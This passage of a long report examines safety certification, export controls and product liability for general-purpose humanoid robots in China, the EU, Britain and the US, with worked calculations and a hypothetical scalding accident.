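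Both humanoids are also network products under Chinese cybersecurity law. Their maker may not install malicious programs, must fix security flaws and must provide security maintenance for the promised period. Since September 2021, it has also had to report vulnerabilities in its products to MIIT within two days of learning of them. These duties could help stop a hacker from taking over a robot, but they do not cover a robot that misjudges a scene without outside interference.

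China's main rules on generative AI date from August 2023 and apply to services that generate text, images, sound, video or similar content for the public. A household humanoid that chats with its owner probably includes such a service, in which case the provider must prevent unlawful content and protect users' data. A VLA that produces only motor commands does not fit the definition well, so the rules may require the developer of a talking robot to control what it says but not how it handles dangerous objects such as knives.

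### Export licences from 29 December

The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 海关总署公布对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制的决定* (2026) adds legged robots to China's list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Unless an exception applies, a robot needs a licence if it meets any one of these thresholds:

| | Robots that walk on feet | Robots with wheels on their legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | At least 80 kg with its battery and rated load, or 65 kg without the battery | Same |
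| Temperature | Works reliably at 55°C or above, or at −30°C or below | Same |
| Communication | By radio set or satellite | Same |
| Top speed | At least 20 km/h | At least 25 km/h |
| Range | At least 15 km | At least 25 km |
| Jump length | At least 60 cm | At least 100 cm |
| Height it can climb over | At least 30 cm | At least 80 cm |

A note under the thresholds exempts one- and two-legged robots from the hardware entry unless they can be joined together into a machine that the entry covers. An ordinary two-legged humanoid therefore seems to need no licence, however heavy it is, and the entry mainly affects four-legged robots. Modern Robotics' *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026) says that Unitree's small R1 humanoid falls well below the weight limit, but the official wording already excludes it because it has two legs.

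The controls on parts are also narrow. An integrated joint, which combines a motor with gears, sensors and electronics, needs a licence only if the manufacturer designed it specially for a controlled robot. Its maximum torque (turning force) must also exceed both 200 newton-metres and 100 newton-metres per kilogram of the joint's mass. A 2.5 kg joint that produces 260 newton-metres exceeds both thresholds, at 104 per kilogram, while a 3 kg joint with the same torque exceeds only the first.

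The software and technology entries are much broader, because they apply to all legged robots, including humanoids. They cover operating systems, simulators and systems for training models, as well as technology for dexterous hands, movement control and task decisions. A Chinese company may therefore be able to ship a humanoid to Germany without a licence but need one to share the system that trained it. Movement control technology for basic research is exempt. The announcement does not mention trained model weights, which the American import restrictions expressly include.

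According to Xinhua's *我国对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制* (2026), the Commerce Ministry justifies the controls by pointing to military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and promises to approve applications that meet the rules. The licences also give the government leverage over foreign robot makers, because Chinese parts are cheaper. Modern Robotics cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the actuators for one humanoid cost about $22,000 from China in 2025 and $58,000 from elsewhere. Like the American restrictions, the controls concern national security, and their thresholds are not based on whether a robot is safe around people.

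### Safety rules or a plan for growth?

The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the February standard system as a significant step towards regulating the industry. Robotics & Automation News (2026) saw it mainly as a sign that the industry was moving from demonstrations to coordinated production.

Good evidence supports the second reading. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 makes robotics central to its industrial system. In June, MIIT and the regulator of state-owned companies launched a programme to put humanoids into regular use and build the capacity to deploy 10,000 of them. The same month, MIIT proposed a standard for humanoids in electrical substations, where wheeled robots can't reach about 30% of the inspection points. Zhou's *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景*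 (2026) reports that the lack of standards had become an obstacle to using humanoids there on a large scale. E Lei compares common interfaces to standard screw holes, which let a supplier make one part for many robots.

A standard can help an industry grow and still prevent injuries. A limit on a robot's force, for example, protects a child whatever the ministry's motive for adopting it. But the ministry that wants to deploy humanoids is also in charge of writing the tests, so it has a conflict of interest when a strict test would keep profitable robots off the market.

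China is ahead in planning rules for humanoids, but not yet in making them binding. The EU's Machinery Regulation never mentions humanoids, but from January 2027 it will impose enforceable duties on the warehouse robot's maker. China's six standards will still be voluntary when they start to apply in April. The critics are also largely right about the model, because the published figures measure speed, accuracy and success, and none of the nine proposed subjects is clearly a test of whether a robot recognises danger. The drafters could still add such a test to the mechanical safety standard or the one on AI agents.

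They would also have to decide which robots it applies to. MIIT's August draft defines a humanoid partly by its human-like form, but the same VLA can run a humanoid, a pair of arms on a table or a four-legged robot with a gripper. A mandatory standard limited to humanoids could require a test for the humanoid but not for the other two, even if all three did the same task in the same kitchen.

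## Can existing safety standards certify a robot with no fixed task?

Existing standards can certify parts of a general-purpose robot, such as its emergency stop or a limit on its force, but they offer no established way to certify how the robot decides what to do. The committees wrote them for robots with a known job, and the newest edition of the main industrial standard ties safety to the job more closely than the previous edition did.

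### Which standard covers which robot

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes the main international standards on robot safety. Its standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has one part for the robot's maker and another for the integrator. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2025 edition with the 2011 edition. In the new edition, the chapter on design is about three times as long and covers cybersecurity for the first time. The new edition also replaces the concept of a "collaborative robot" with that of a "collaborative application", because an arm that is safe handing over sponges may not be safe handing over knives.

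ISO 10218 excludes household consumer products and service robots that deal with the public. These come under ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal care robots. In June 2026, ISO listed a final draft of a replacement that covers service robots in personal and commercial use but not industrial or medical robots.

Neither standard is specifically about robots that need power to stay upright. ISO is writing one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that balance on legs or wheels. It was a committee draft in June 2026. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a component supplier in the working group, describes a three-year timeline that began in July 2025, so the standard may not appear until mid-2028.

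The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. According to ISO, it also leaves out the hazards of freezer work and dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal. The warehouse humanoid could therefore comply with the finished standard, but that would not show that it can carry acid safely.

| Robot and place | ISO standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm in a factory | 10218 | Published in 2025 |
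| Mobile robot that doesn't need to balance, in a closed workplace | 26058-1 | Working draft |
| Humanoid in a closed workplace | 25785-1 | Committee draft |
| Humanoid carrying acid or working in a freezer | 25785-1 leaves out these hazards | No specific standard |
| Service robot in a home or shop | 13482 | 2014 edition; revision in final draft |
| Humanoid in a home or shop | 13482, which is not specific to balancing robots | Same |

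The standard that applies to a robot can change within a minute. A humanoid that restocks a supermarket would come under the industrial draft in a locked storeroom and under ISO 13482 once it walks onto the shop floor. A study group on humanoids at the engineering association IEEE recommended new standards on classification, stability and interaction with people, but makers cannot certify a robot against recommendations. Sárosi found that safety standards were adapting more slowly than the technology.

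### How engineers certify a safety function

Certification starts with a risk assessment of the robot's declared use, carried out under the general machinery standard ISO 12100. If the maker relies on a control system to deal with a remaining hazard, for example by stopping the robot when someone opens a gate, that safety function must meet a specified reliability level.

ISO 13849-1 has five such levels, from a to e. The right one depends on how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could get out of the way. At level d, a safety function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and at level e less than one per ten million. The new ISO 10218 requires level d for all robots except its lightest class, which can use level b. Arms in that class may weigh no more than 10 kg, push with no more than 50 newtons (roughly the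 weight of a 5 kg bag) and move no faster than 25 centimetres per second.

Engineers then calculate whether the design reaches its level. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a study from Siemens, give the example of an emergency stop with three parts. A button detects the demand, a safety controller evaluates it, and two heavy-duty switches called contactors cut the power. Adding up the expected dangerous failures per hour gives:

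0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ + 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ = 7.35 × 10⁻⁹

This is about one failure in 136 million hours, comfortably within level e. The rate is calculated, because running one stop button for that long would take more than 15,000 years. The figure for the contactors comes from data on how many times such switches operate before they wear out. It also reflects the use of two contactors and automatic checks that detect at least 99% of dangerous faults. Finally, the maker verifies the design, for instance by disabling one contactor to confirm that the other still cuts the power.

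Engineers can measure how quickly a contactor wears out in a laboratory, but they cannot rate a learned model this way because its mistakes, such as mistaking acid for water, don't come from wear. The model also tends to repeat a mistake in similar scenes, so adding a second copy of it provides much less protection than adding a second contactor.

### How fast may a robot touch someone?

Limits on contact are easier to apply to a general-purpose robot, because they depend mostly on the robot's body and the person's. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 takes these limits from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066. They rest partly on a University of Mainz study that measured the pressure at which pain begins at 29 places on the body in 100 healthy adults (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026).

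The model behind the limits treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring, the flesh, between them. When the robot hits someone at speed v, the spring compresses until both masses are moving together. By then it has absorbed energy of ½μv², where μ is the "reduced mass" of the pair, equal to 1/(1/m_R + 1/m_H) for a robot of mass m_R and a body part of mass m_H. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds energy of F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force within the limit F:

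v = F / √(μk)

Suppose a humanoid reaches out with an arm whose moving parts weigh 8 kg, holding a 1 kg object. The specification counts half the moving mass plus the load, so m_R is 5 kg. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the values for each part of the body. The force limits double for a brief impact, except on the skull, forehead and face. For the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives a limit of 280 newtons for the first half-second and 140 after that.

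For the face, μ is 2.34 kg and k is 75,000 newtons per metre, so v = 65 / √(2.34 × 75,000), or 0.16 metres per second. The same calculation gives the other speeds in this table:

| Body part | Force limit for a brief knock | Stiffness | Effective mass | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.40 m/s |
| Chest | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.84 m/s |
| Forehead | 130 N | 150 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.22 m/s |
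| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.16 m/s |

At the limit for the face, the arm would take almost four seconds to reach 60 centimetres. That is cautious for adults, since pain begins well before injury. But the Mainz study did not include toddlers or frail elderly people, who are among the people most likely to share a home with a robot. Zanella and colleagues also argue that the formula can underestimate the risk when a wall or table traps the person and stops them from recoiling.

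The task still matters, because the specification limits pressure as well as force. A sharp object concentrates force on a small area, so an arm has to move much more slowly when holding a knife than when holding a sponge. If the robot does not recognise the knife, it may apply the wrong limit.

### When switching off makes the robot fall

All of these speeds are for a robot that stays on its feet. In *Toy models for the falling chimney*, Varieschi and Kamiya derive how fast a rigid rod turns as it topples from rest about its base. For a rod of length L tilted at an angle θ from the vertical, the square of the angular speed is 3(g/L)(1 − cos θ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. As the rod reaches the horizontal, cos θ is zero and its tip is moving at √(3gL).

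For a humanoid 1.7 metres tall, about the height of NEO, this speed is √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7), or 7.1 metres per second. That is about 45 times the speed limit for touching a face in the example above, and faster than an object dropped from the same height would land. The robot's head would already be moving at 4.9 metres per second when it was 90 centimetres from the floor, roughly the height of a toddler. A real humanoid bends as it falls and its joints resist, so it may land more slowly, but it would have to lose nearly all of that speed to meet the limits.

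The usual emergency stop, which cuts the power, does not suit a humanoid. Most factory machines stay harmless without power or software, but a humanoid's safe state depends on the same kind of software that may have just failed. Stopping too abruptly can also knock it over. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before stopping.

Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap". They built a work cell for a Unitree G1 with an emergency stop, a safety controller and a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who walks in. Engineers can use established methods to assess everything up to the stop command, but they can't assess the robot's response this way because its balancing software has no failure data and its onboard computer is not safety-rated.

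The robot took between 0.3 and 1 second to stop, which brought the worst-case response time to about 1.1 seconds. The formula for placing a light curtain assumes people walk at 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, a person could cover nearly 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds, more than the shorter side of the cell, even before allowing for a robot walking towards them.

Better software can make a controlled stop more reliable. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to stop a simulated G1 as it walked or ran, then tested it on new poses and speeds taken from recordings of human movement. The policy succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts but became unreliable at around 2 to 3 metres per second, a jogging pace. If a robot had to make such a stop once every 1,000 hours, a 3.6% failure rate would mean 36 failed stops per million hours,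 whereas level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure in that time.

The same system estimates whether the robot can still stop upright and, if not, lets it go down with its joints damped. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) also trains a monitor, meant to keep the robot in states from which it can reach a stable standing posture. Ding and colleagues accept that such monitors can reduce the risk, but point out that an estimate learned from data is not a certifiable guarantee.

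Padding can soften a robot's fall. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped a 5 kg weight from one metre onto a material that stiffens on impact. A 12 mm layer cut the peak force by 87%, from 86.8 to 11.2 kilonewtons. With this padding, a 42 kg humanoid survived repeated falls undamaged. The tests mainly measured damage to the robot and the floor, so they do not show that a person underneath would be safe. For many jobs, a simpler solution is to put the arms on a wide, heavy wheeled base that stays upright without power.

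### Three million hours without a failure

If engineers can't calculate a learned model's failure rate from its parts, they can try to measure it by running the robot. If dangerous failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5% when λn is ln 20, or about 3. So if the robot runs for n hours without a dangerous failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour.

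Showing that a robot meets level d, which requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours, would take three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots working eight hours a day would reach that total in just over a year. A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Small tests therefore prove very little. Ding and colleagues cut the G1's communications 12 times and it came to a balanced stop every time, but that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%.

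The three million hours also apply to only one version of the model. If the company replaces the model every three months, the fleet of 1,000 robots never reaches that total on any version. The result also depends on the mix of tasks. If the robots spend 1% of their time carrying hot drinks, the test includes only 30,000 hours of that work, enough to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 hours. A care home that uses the robot mainly to serve tea would be relying on evidence a hundred times weaker than the figure for all tasks combined.

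Developers can shorten the process by running simulations, staging difficult situations more often than they occur in ordinary life, or showing that an update left most of the robot's behaviour unchanged. Each shortcut replaces hours of work with an argument that the test resembles reality, and that argument can be wrong. In the HomeLoop experiment, a simulated robot passed every task in one house, but in other houses it switched off the stove while people were cooking.

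### A conventional safety layer

Many engineers would argue that the learned model doesn't need to be certified if a separate, conventional safety layer sits between it and the motors. This layer checks each movement command from the model against fixed limits on speed, force and position, then lets it through, changes it or stops the robot. Zanella and colleagues describe a version called a safety filter, which alters the command as little as possible while keeping the robot within the limits. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 already has requirements for several functions such a layer needs, including speed monitoring and limits on stopping distance.

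This approach makes a low rate of dangerous movements easier to achieve and to test. Suppose the model commands a dangerous movement once every 1,000 hours, and the layer misses one in 1,000 of those commands. If the layer's misses are independent of the model's errors, a dangerous command reaches the motors once in a million hours. Engineers can also test the layer quickly by sending it dangerous commands on purpose. Blocking about 3,000 in a row would support the figure of one in 1,000, as long as the test commands resemble those a faulty model would produce. The maker can then replace the model without starting again, because the layer stays the same.

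But a simple layer makes the robot slow. For the robot arm that Zanella and colleagues analyse, the safe speed averages 2.2 metres per second if the layer has information showing that the arm could only knock someone's hand. Without information about which part of the body the arm might hit, or whether the person could be trapped, the layer must apply the limit for the worst case, a trapped face, which is 0.1 metres per second. Higher speeds require the layer to recognise people and predict contact, often with another learned model. That brings back part of the original problem, although detecting people is a fixed task and much easier to test than housework.

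The approach is also weaker for humanoids than for robot arms on a stable base, because a layer that blocks a dangerous step still depends on the balancing software to keep the robot upright.

The layer's most serious limitation is that it can't detect when the robot is doing the wrong thing. For example, a robot might bring an elderly man a glass of water and two of his wife's heart tablets. If it moves slowly, grips the glass gently and stops before touching his hand, it breaks no limit on speed, force or position, so the layer won't stop it.

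The maker could add a barcode scanner that checks every medicine packet against the man's prescriptions. This would be a good safety function, and engineers could give it a reliability level. But someone has to think of the hazard first and find a way to measure it. The same robot might give peanut butter to a child with an allergy, put bleach in a drinks bottle or leave a tea towel on the hob, and each mistake would need its own check. A second general AI model could look for all of them, but it may miss the same mistakes as the first. Guru and colleagues found highly correlated failures even among robot policies with quite different designs, so a maker could not multiply the two models' failure rates to estimate how often both would fail.

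### Scenario tests and safety cases

Regulators could assess a robot's judgement with two methods they use for driverless cars: fixed scenario tests and safety cases. In a scenario test, an examiner might put a bottle of bleach next to the orange juice, ask the robot for a drink and record what it brings.

A robot that passes 300 such tests without a mistake probably fails less than 1% of the time, by the same 3/n rule. This holds only if the 300 scenes are a random sample of the situations the robot will meet, and there is no complete list of kitchens to sample from. If the examiner publishes the scenes, a robot could also learn to leave that bottle of bleach alone but still pour from an unlabelled one.

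A safety case can use more kinds of evidence. The maker might combine the calculated reliability of the force limit, the contact speeds, the scenario results and the hours of use, and explain which of them still hold after an update. The maker would also have to explain what protects people from mistakes that the safety layer can't detect. But only an assessor who knows both machinery and AI is likely to find gaps in the argument. ISO 13849-1 includes a numerical measure of how reliable an emergency stop is, but no comparable measure of how well a robot makes decisions.

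The better choice is a safety case that includes scenario tests, some of them kept secret from the maker. But "household chores" is too broad a claim for anyone to support with evidence. A maker could start with laundry and dishes, exclude medicines, and add tasks as the evidence improves, much as a robotaxi company adds districts. The maker would also need evidence that the exclusion works, because a robot that doesn't recognise a loose tablet on the kitchen counter can't refuse to handle it.

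## Who pays when a robot injures someone?

A robot can pass every available test and still injure someone. Liability law then determines who pays for the treatment and lost wages. The injured person has to find someone to hold responsible, and with a household robot, more than one party may be responsible.

Suppose a woman visits a friend who owns a humanoid robot. One company built the robot, which runs a second company's AI model. A third company, the adapter, retrained that model to serve food and drink, and sells the result as an add-on. The friend asks the robot to give the visitor some tea. It fills a cup with near-boiling tea, holds it out and lets go before she has gripped it. The tea scalds her arm, and she can't work for six weeks.

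She saw the cup fall, but she can't tell why:

| Possible cause | Whose doing | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty sensor in the hand signalled that someone had taken the cup | Robot maker | The hand and the robot's internal records |
| The model misjudged where her fingers were | Model developer | Camera images, the model version and its test results |
| Retraining taught the robot to hand things over too quickly | Adapter | The training examples |
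| The friend had switched off a slower mode for hot drinks | Owner | The robot's settings |

More than one of these may be true. The friend owns the robot, but the companies hold most of the other evidence. If the model runs in the cloud, then by the time the visitor leaves hospital, its developer may have replaced the version that was running when the robot dropped the cup.

The visitor has no contract with any of the companies. She can claim that one of them was careless, or bring a strict-liability claim, which requires her to prove a defect rather than carelessness.

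### A defect in behaviour

The legal scholar Mindy Duffourc argues that products with AI components show "behavior" rather than the static conditions that courts usually examine, and that the law has standards of behaviour for people but not for products. Her paper is summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026). An engineer can compare a kettle's broken handle with a sound one, but when a robot drops a cup, its model may be identical to every other copy and work just as it did in testing.

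Suppose the robot drops one hot cup in 100,000 and a careful person drops one in 20,000. A court that looks at the robot's overall record might find it safer than a person and therefore not defective, and the visitor would get nothing under strict liability. A court that looks only at this handover would probably find the robot unsafe, because nobody should let go of a full cup in mid-air. The second approach compensates the visitor but makes the companies pay for very rare mistakes. A good argument for it is that a waiter with an excellent record is still liable if he carelessly scalds a guest.

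Causation is also hard to prove. An expert could feed the recorded camera images back into the same version of the model to see whether the robot would drop the cup again. But some models, including π0, start each movement from random numbers, so most of the replays might show a safe handover even if an intermittent fault in the model caused the drop. For robots that keep learning, CMS also raises the questions of when a defect arises and how long the maker has to watch for one.

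### Whom the visitor can sue in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) gives the most detailed answers. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. A humanoid robot sold in November 2026 would therefore fall under the 1985 directive, even if it injured someone in 2030.

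The new directive counts software as a product. That includes software as a service, according to Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, which matters for a robot that takes its commands from the cloud. The visitor could sue all three companies:

- **The robot maker** is liable for the whole robot, including any defective component added within its control. If the maker approved the add-on for its robots, the add-on is within its control.
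- **The model developer** is liable if the model was defective and made the robot defective. It can escape by proving that the fault lay in the robot's design or in the robot maker's instructions.
- **The adapter** is liable on similar terms if its add-on became part of the robot with the maker's consent. If the friend installed the add-on without that consent, the visitor can still sue the adapter, because the add-on is a product in its own right.

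If the robot comes from outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer. If there is no importer or authorised representative in the EU, she can sue the firm that stored and dispatched the robot. Any liable company may have to pay her in full, and can then recover part of the money from the others. A robot maker can agree by contract not to recover money from a software supplier that is a small firm. This protects start-ups, but the robot maker then bears the cost.

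Under the directive, a court may reduce what the companies owe if the visitor herself was at fault, but not because a third party, such as the friend, contributed to the accident. The terms of use that the friend accepted do not limit the visitor's claim either.

A claim against the friend depends on national law, not the directive, and usually requires proof that the friend was careless. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025. Asking a robot for tea is not obviously careless, though it might be if the friend ignored a warning about hot drinks.

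The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. If a university had published the model for anyone to use, the visitor could not sue the university under it. She could still sue the company that built the model into a robot and sold it. A developer that gives its model away to attract customers for a paid service may not be exempt.

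### Updates, disclosure and presumptions

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The directive removes this defence when the defect was caused by software, an update or the lack of a safety update, and the cause was within the manufacturer's control. If an update changed how a robot releases a cup, for example, the manufacturer can't rely on the robot's good condition when it left the factory. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. But a later, safer version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

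To get evidence from the company, the visitor first has to show the court enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court then orders the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, such as a video marked with the sensor readings instead of thousands of lines of raw data. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

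The visitor can obtain the same presumption by showing an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use, and dropping tea in mid-air looks like one. An obvious malfunction would be harder to show if the robot had gently put the cup down within reach of the visitor's toddler. Its hand and grip would have worked properly, so the visitor would have to argue that putting the cup there was itself a malfunction.

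Courts also presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. EU machinery law requires that machines not drop what they are holding. The visitor could point to that rule if the humanoid counts as machinery, but not if it counts as a household appliance. The unsettled question of how to classify humanoids may therefore affect her compensation as well as the maker's paperwork.

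The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the product is complex, proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the visitor shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Showing that a defect is likely is much easier than explaining why a neural network opened the robot's hand, though she will probably still need an expert.

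The companies have one defence that suits learned models fairly well. They are not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence. The test is what anyone could have discovered, not what the company knew. It should be hard to meet for hot drinks, because the company could have tested more handovers, and easier for a strange combination of objects that no tester would have thought of.

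EU countries must write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the new law applies from 9 December. Nicolas (2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*) calls it the first comprehensive overhaul of German product liability since 1989 and expects the courts to work out when a software error justifies compensation. If a country misses the deadline, the visitor can't use the directive directly against a private company, but judges there must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

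### A British law written for goods

Great Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is based on the EU's old directive. The visitor can sue the robot maker without proving carelessness, but Pinsent Masons point out that the Act applies to physical products. A model installed before the sale is best understood as part of the robot. It is doubtful whether a model downloaded later counts as a product, so a strict-liability claim against its developer or adapter might fail.

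Under the 1987 Act, the robot maker also escapes liability if the defect did not exist when it supplied the robot, a defence that the new EU directive restricts. If a later update caused the accident, the visitor may have to sue for negligence instead and prove which company was careless, and how. She could also sue her friend, because people who control a home owe visitors reasonable care.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, called the Act "no longer fit for purpose" in *Product Liability* (2025), the terms of reference for its review. Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon* reports the Commission's concern that people find it hard in practice to bring successful claims. The Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on extending the law to software and making the hardest cases easier to prove, according to its project web page, *Product liability*. The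 final report is due in late 2027, and any change in the law would come later.

Britain has a simpler scheme for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the vehicle's insurer pays the victim first and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. A pedestrian has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but not which company's software failed. *Law Commission Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (Bevan, 2019) explains that the product-liability dispute moves to the insurer's later claim. The insurer then faces the same uncertainty over software, but it is better placed than the victim to carry that risk.

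If the humanoid were a self-driving car, the visitor could use this scheme. Britain has no equivalent for robots in homes.

### Design and fault in the United States

Product liability in the US is mainly state law, which usually recognises three kinds of defect: a unit that departs from its intended design, a bad design, and an inadequate warning. A faulty hand sensor is a defect of the first kind. If a robot injures someone while its model is working as trained, the argument is about the design.

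In many states, the visitor would need to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Her expert could do this without redesigning the neural network, for example by proposing a lidded cup, cooler water or a conventional controller that keeps the fingers closed until it measures a steady pull. A jury can understand all of these, and the visitor's lawyers would probably rather argue about them than about training data.

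American courts disagree about whether software is a product. Duffourc cites an online gambling app that counted as a product in one state but not in another. This disagreement could protect the model developer and the adapter from strict liability, because they supplied only software, but they could still face negligence claims. The robot maker doesn't have this protection, because a humanoid is clearly a product.

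Before trial, the visitor's lawyers can demand internal documents and question engineers under oath. This is expensive, so lawyers who work for a share of the damages may not take the case unless the burn is serious.

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the nearest guide to how a jury might see the accident, although it concerned driver assistance and a human was still legally driving. In April 2019, George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Benavides died and Angulo was injured.

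The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have included three features: a block on using Autopilot where the crash happened, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They also criticised the warnings, but they did not argue that Tesla should have built a better neural network. Tesla had said it could not find crash data from the car's computer, but an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered it.

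In August 2025, the jury held Tesla 33% responsible. It put the compensatory damages at $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.57 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

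Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports.

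Florida normally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. Tesla's supporters calculate the limit from Tesla's share of that award, which gives a maximum of $127.71 million. The trial judge used the full $129 million, which gave a limit of $387 million, and the jury's punitive award was below that limit.

The division of fault also affects how much the visitor in the scalding case could collect from the companies. In Florida, each defendant generally pays only its own share of the compensatory damages. If a jury valued her losses at $100,000 and blamed her friend for 40% of the accident, the companies would owe $60,000 and she would have to seek the rest from her friend. Under the EU directive, she could collect the whole sum from the robot maker. Some other US states also let a victim recover everything from one defendant.

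### Producer or seller in China

China's Civil Code lets the visitor claim from either the robot's producer or its seller. This helps someone who can find the seller but can't tell which of several technology companies was responsible. If the seller pays for a defect that the producer caused, it can recover the money from the producer.

The Product Quality Law defines a defect as an unreasonable danger, or as failure to meet a national or industry standard for health and safety where one exists. China's mandatory standards for humanoids are still proposals, so for now the visitor would mainly have to argue that the robot was unreasonably dangerous. Once the standards apply, she could show a defect much more directly by proving that the robot breached them.

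The law defines products as things processed or manufactured for sale and does not mention software, so it is uncertain whether the model developer and the adapter are producers. As in Britain, a producer can argue that the defect did not exist when it released the product. But the Civil Code requires producers and sellers who discover a defect later to act, for example by warning customers or recalling the product. If they don't, they are liable for the further harm. When someone dies or is seriously injured, a court can award punitive damages against a company that knowingly sold a defective product or failed to take such action.

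Claimants in China can ask the court to order a company to produce specific documents or electronic data it controls, but they have no right to broad, American-style discovery. If the company refuses without good reason, the court may accept the claimant's account of what the records contain. The visitor would have difficulty knowing which records to ask for.

Shenzhen has a local rule for driverless cars that resembles Britain's. The owner or manager of the car compensates the victim and can then claim against the producer or seller if a defect caused the crash.

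### Insurance and losses nobody covers

Winning in court does not help the visitor if the adapter is a start-up with no money. Drivers must have insurance almost everywhere, but none of the four jurisdictions requires insurance for a household robot. The robot maker may have product-liability cover. Her friend's home insurance may pay for injuries to guests, but usually only if the friend is legally liable, and many policies were written for ordinary household hazards such as dogs and loose stair carpets. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), an article for German insurance brokers, warns that the new liability law may leave businesses with gaps in their cover.

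Insurers also have a problem with robots that share a model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 robots, each with a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a €50,000 claim. It should expect ten claims a year, costing €500,000 in total. If the accidents are independent, it will receive between 4 and 16 claims in about 19 years out of 20, and can set a price with some confidence.

If the only danger were instead a faulty update that made every robot injure someone, with a one-in-1,000 chance of arriving in any year, the average would still be ten claims a year. But almost every year would have no claims, and a year with the faulty update would have 10,000, costing €500 million. Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes. An insurer that can't tell where a fleet lies may charge high premiums, cap its payments or refuse cover.

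Germany's old law capped a company's strict liability at €85 million for all personal injuries from the same defect. The new law has no such cap, which helps victims when one defect affects a whole fleet but makes the worst case harder to insure.

If the robot had scalded an employee at work, different insurance would apply. American workers' compensation generally pays for treatment and part of the lost wages without proof of fault. In return, the employee usually can't sue the employer, but can still sue the robot maker. British employers must carry insurance for injuries to their staff.

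Some losses fall outside product liability. The EU directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and private data. It does not cover the robot itself or property used only for business. If a warehouse humanoid spilled acid on a customer's stock, the customer would need a contract claim or ordinary negligence law. The directive also excludes financial losses that involve no injury or damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes this point about software agents that make bad purchases, and the same applies to a robot that orders the wrong things. British law also excludes the defective product and business property, and sets a minimum of £275 for damage to private property.

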